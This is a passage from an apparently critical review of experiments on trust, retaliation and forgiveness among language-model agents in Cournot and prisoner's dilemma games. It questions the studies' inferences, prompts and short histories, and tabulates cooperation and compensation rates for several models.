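By round 5 both agents produced 3.75, which gives θ = 1. In round 6 the experimenters made the partner produce 5.625, the most profitable reply to 3.75, and the agent produced 5. In round 7 they cut the partner's output to 2.5, and the agent returned to 3.75. Yao and colleagues report that θ fell to 0 and then rose back to 1.

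The equation doesn't establish either change. It has two unknowns, and for round 6 it reduces to γ = 1 + 9θ. The reported values of θ = 0 and γ = 1 satisfy this, but so do θ = 1 and γ = 10. Yao and colleagues assume that θ is 0. For round 7 the equation becomes γ = 4 − 2θ, and the reported values of θ = 1 and γ = 0 don't satisfy it, because γ = 0 requires θ = 2.

The agent produced more around the betrayal and less around the concession, but an agent with no trust variable would do the same if it copied its partner in switching between two output levels. The timing is also unclear. The players are supposed to move simultaneously, so the agent shouldn't have been able to retaliate in round 6 itself. With one run and no comparison in which the partner made no concession, the experiment can't establish whether the concession caused the agent to lower its output again.

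This θ is not an expected value either. The agent still earned 21.9 in the round of the betrayal, so if it had expected 28.1 and updated at α = 0.2, V would have fallen only to 26.9.

### Newer models after a defection

By late 2026 nobody appears to have repeated the recovery test from the escape room with newer models. The closest evidence comes from Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, who told two copies of a model how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had gone. Each copy could apologise and offer compensation, saw what the other had offered, and then chose its next move. This gives a rough estimate of generosity, q, for the agent that had cooperated while the other defected:

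| Model | Exploited agent cooperates next | Defector offers compensation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 58 of 60 | 29 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 32 of 60 | 14 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21 of 60 | 8 of 30 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 1 of 60 | 30 of 30 |

GPT-5.5's partner had usually just apologised and paid, so its generosity here is weak evidence of how it treats a defector that does neither. If it were always this generous, a constant defector in the standard version of the game would do better than a cooperator, with an average penalty of 0.2 a round compared with 2.

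Compensation seemed to matter for Gemini. Its exploited agents cooperated in all 8 cases where the defector had paid, and in 4 of the 22 where it had only apologised. But the defectors chose whether to pay, so this association doesn't prove that payment caused cooperation. Exploited Mistral agents cooperated in 1 of the 30 cases where the defector had paid. They also urged both sides to choose the defecting option while talking about rebuilding trust, so some of their defections may reflect confusion about the game rather than a refusal to forgive.

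### Prompts, familiar games and short histories

An agent's instructions can produce the behaviour that an experimenter hopes to discover. When Yao and colleagues told agents to maximise their profit in the current round, play settled at the uncooperative equilibrium. Their example of a cooperative prompt, written for a different game, includes instructions to match low bids and punish exploitation. If the agents in the betrayal test had similar instructions, their retaliation and forgiveness came partly from the prompt.

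The Cooperative AI Foundation's warning about classic games in the training data applies most clearly to Ufeoshi and colleagues, who name the prisoner's dilemma in their prompt. It applies less to the escape room and Chu and Huang's scenarios, which were designed for the experiments, although a model may still recognise them as tests of trust.

The histories are also short. The escape room's failure schedules run for eleven games, the Cournot game lasts ten rounds, and the apology experiment covers only a single next move. Agents may behave differently over longer histories. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that agents become less inclined to cooperate as they recall more of the past, although some models cooperate to repair trust after an early defection.

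Results for one model may not hold for its successor. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. But *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs between providers and between generations of models. It also has models play against fixed strategies, including a tit-for-tat player that forgives 10 per cent of defections. Games against such opponents could provide the long, controlled histories needed to estimate how trust recovers.

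There is good evidence that some language-model agents check reliable teams less and respond to failures. The evidence that they hold a separate value for each partner is much weaker, and no study has yet measured how fast such a value recovers. Trust as expected value can support cooperation among these agents only if the estimate governs what they do. A designer has to test this by giving the agents choices with known payoffs, not by relying on what they say about trust.
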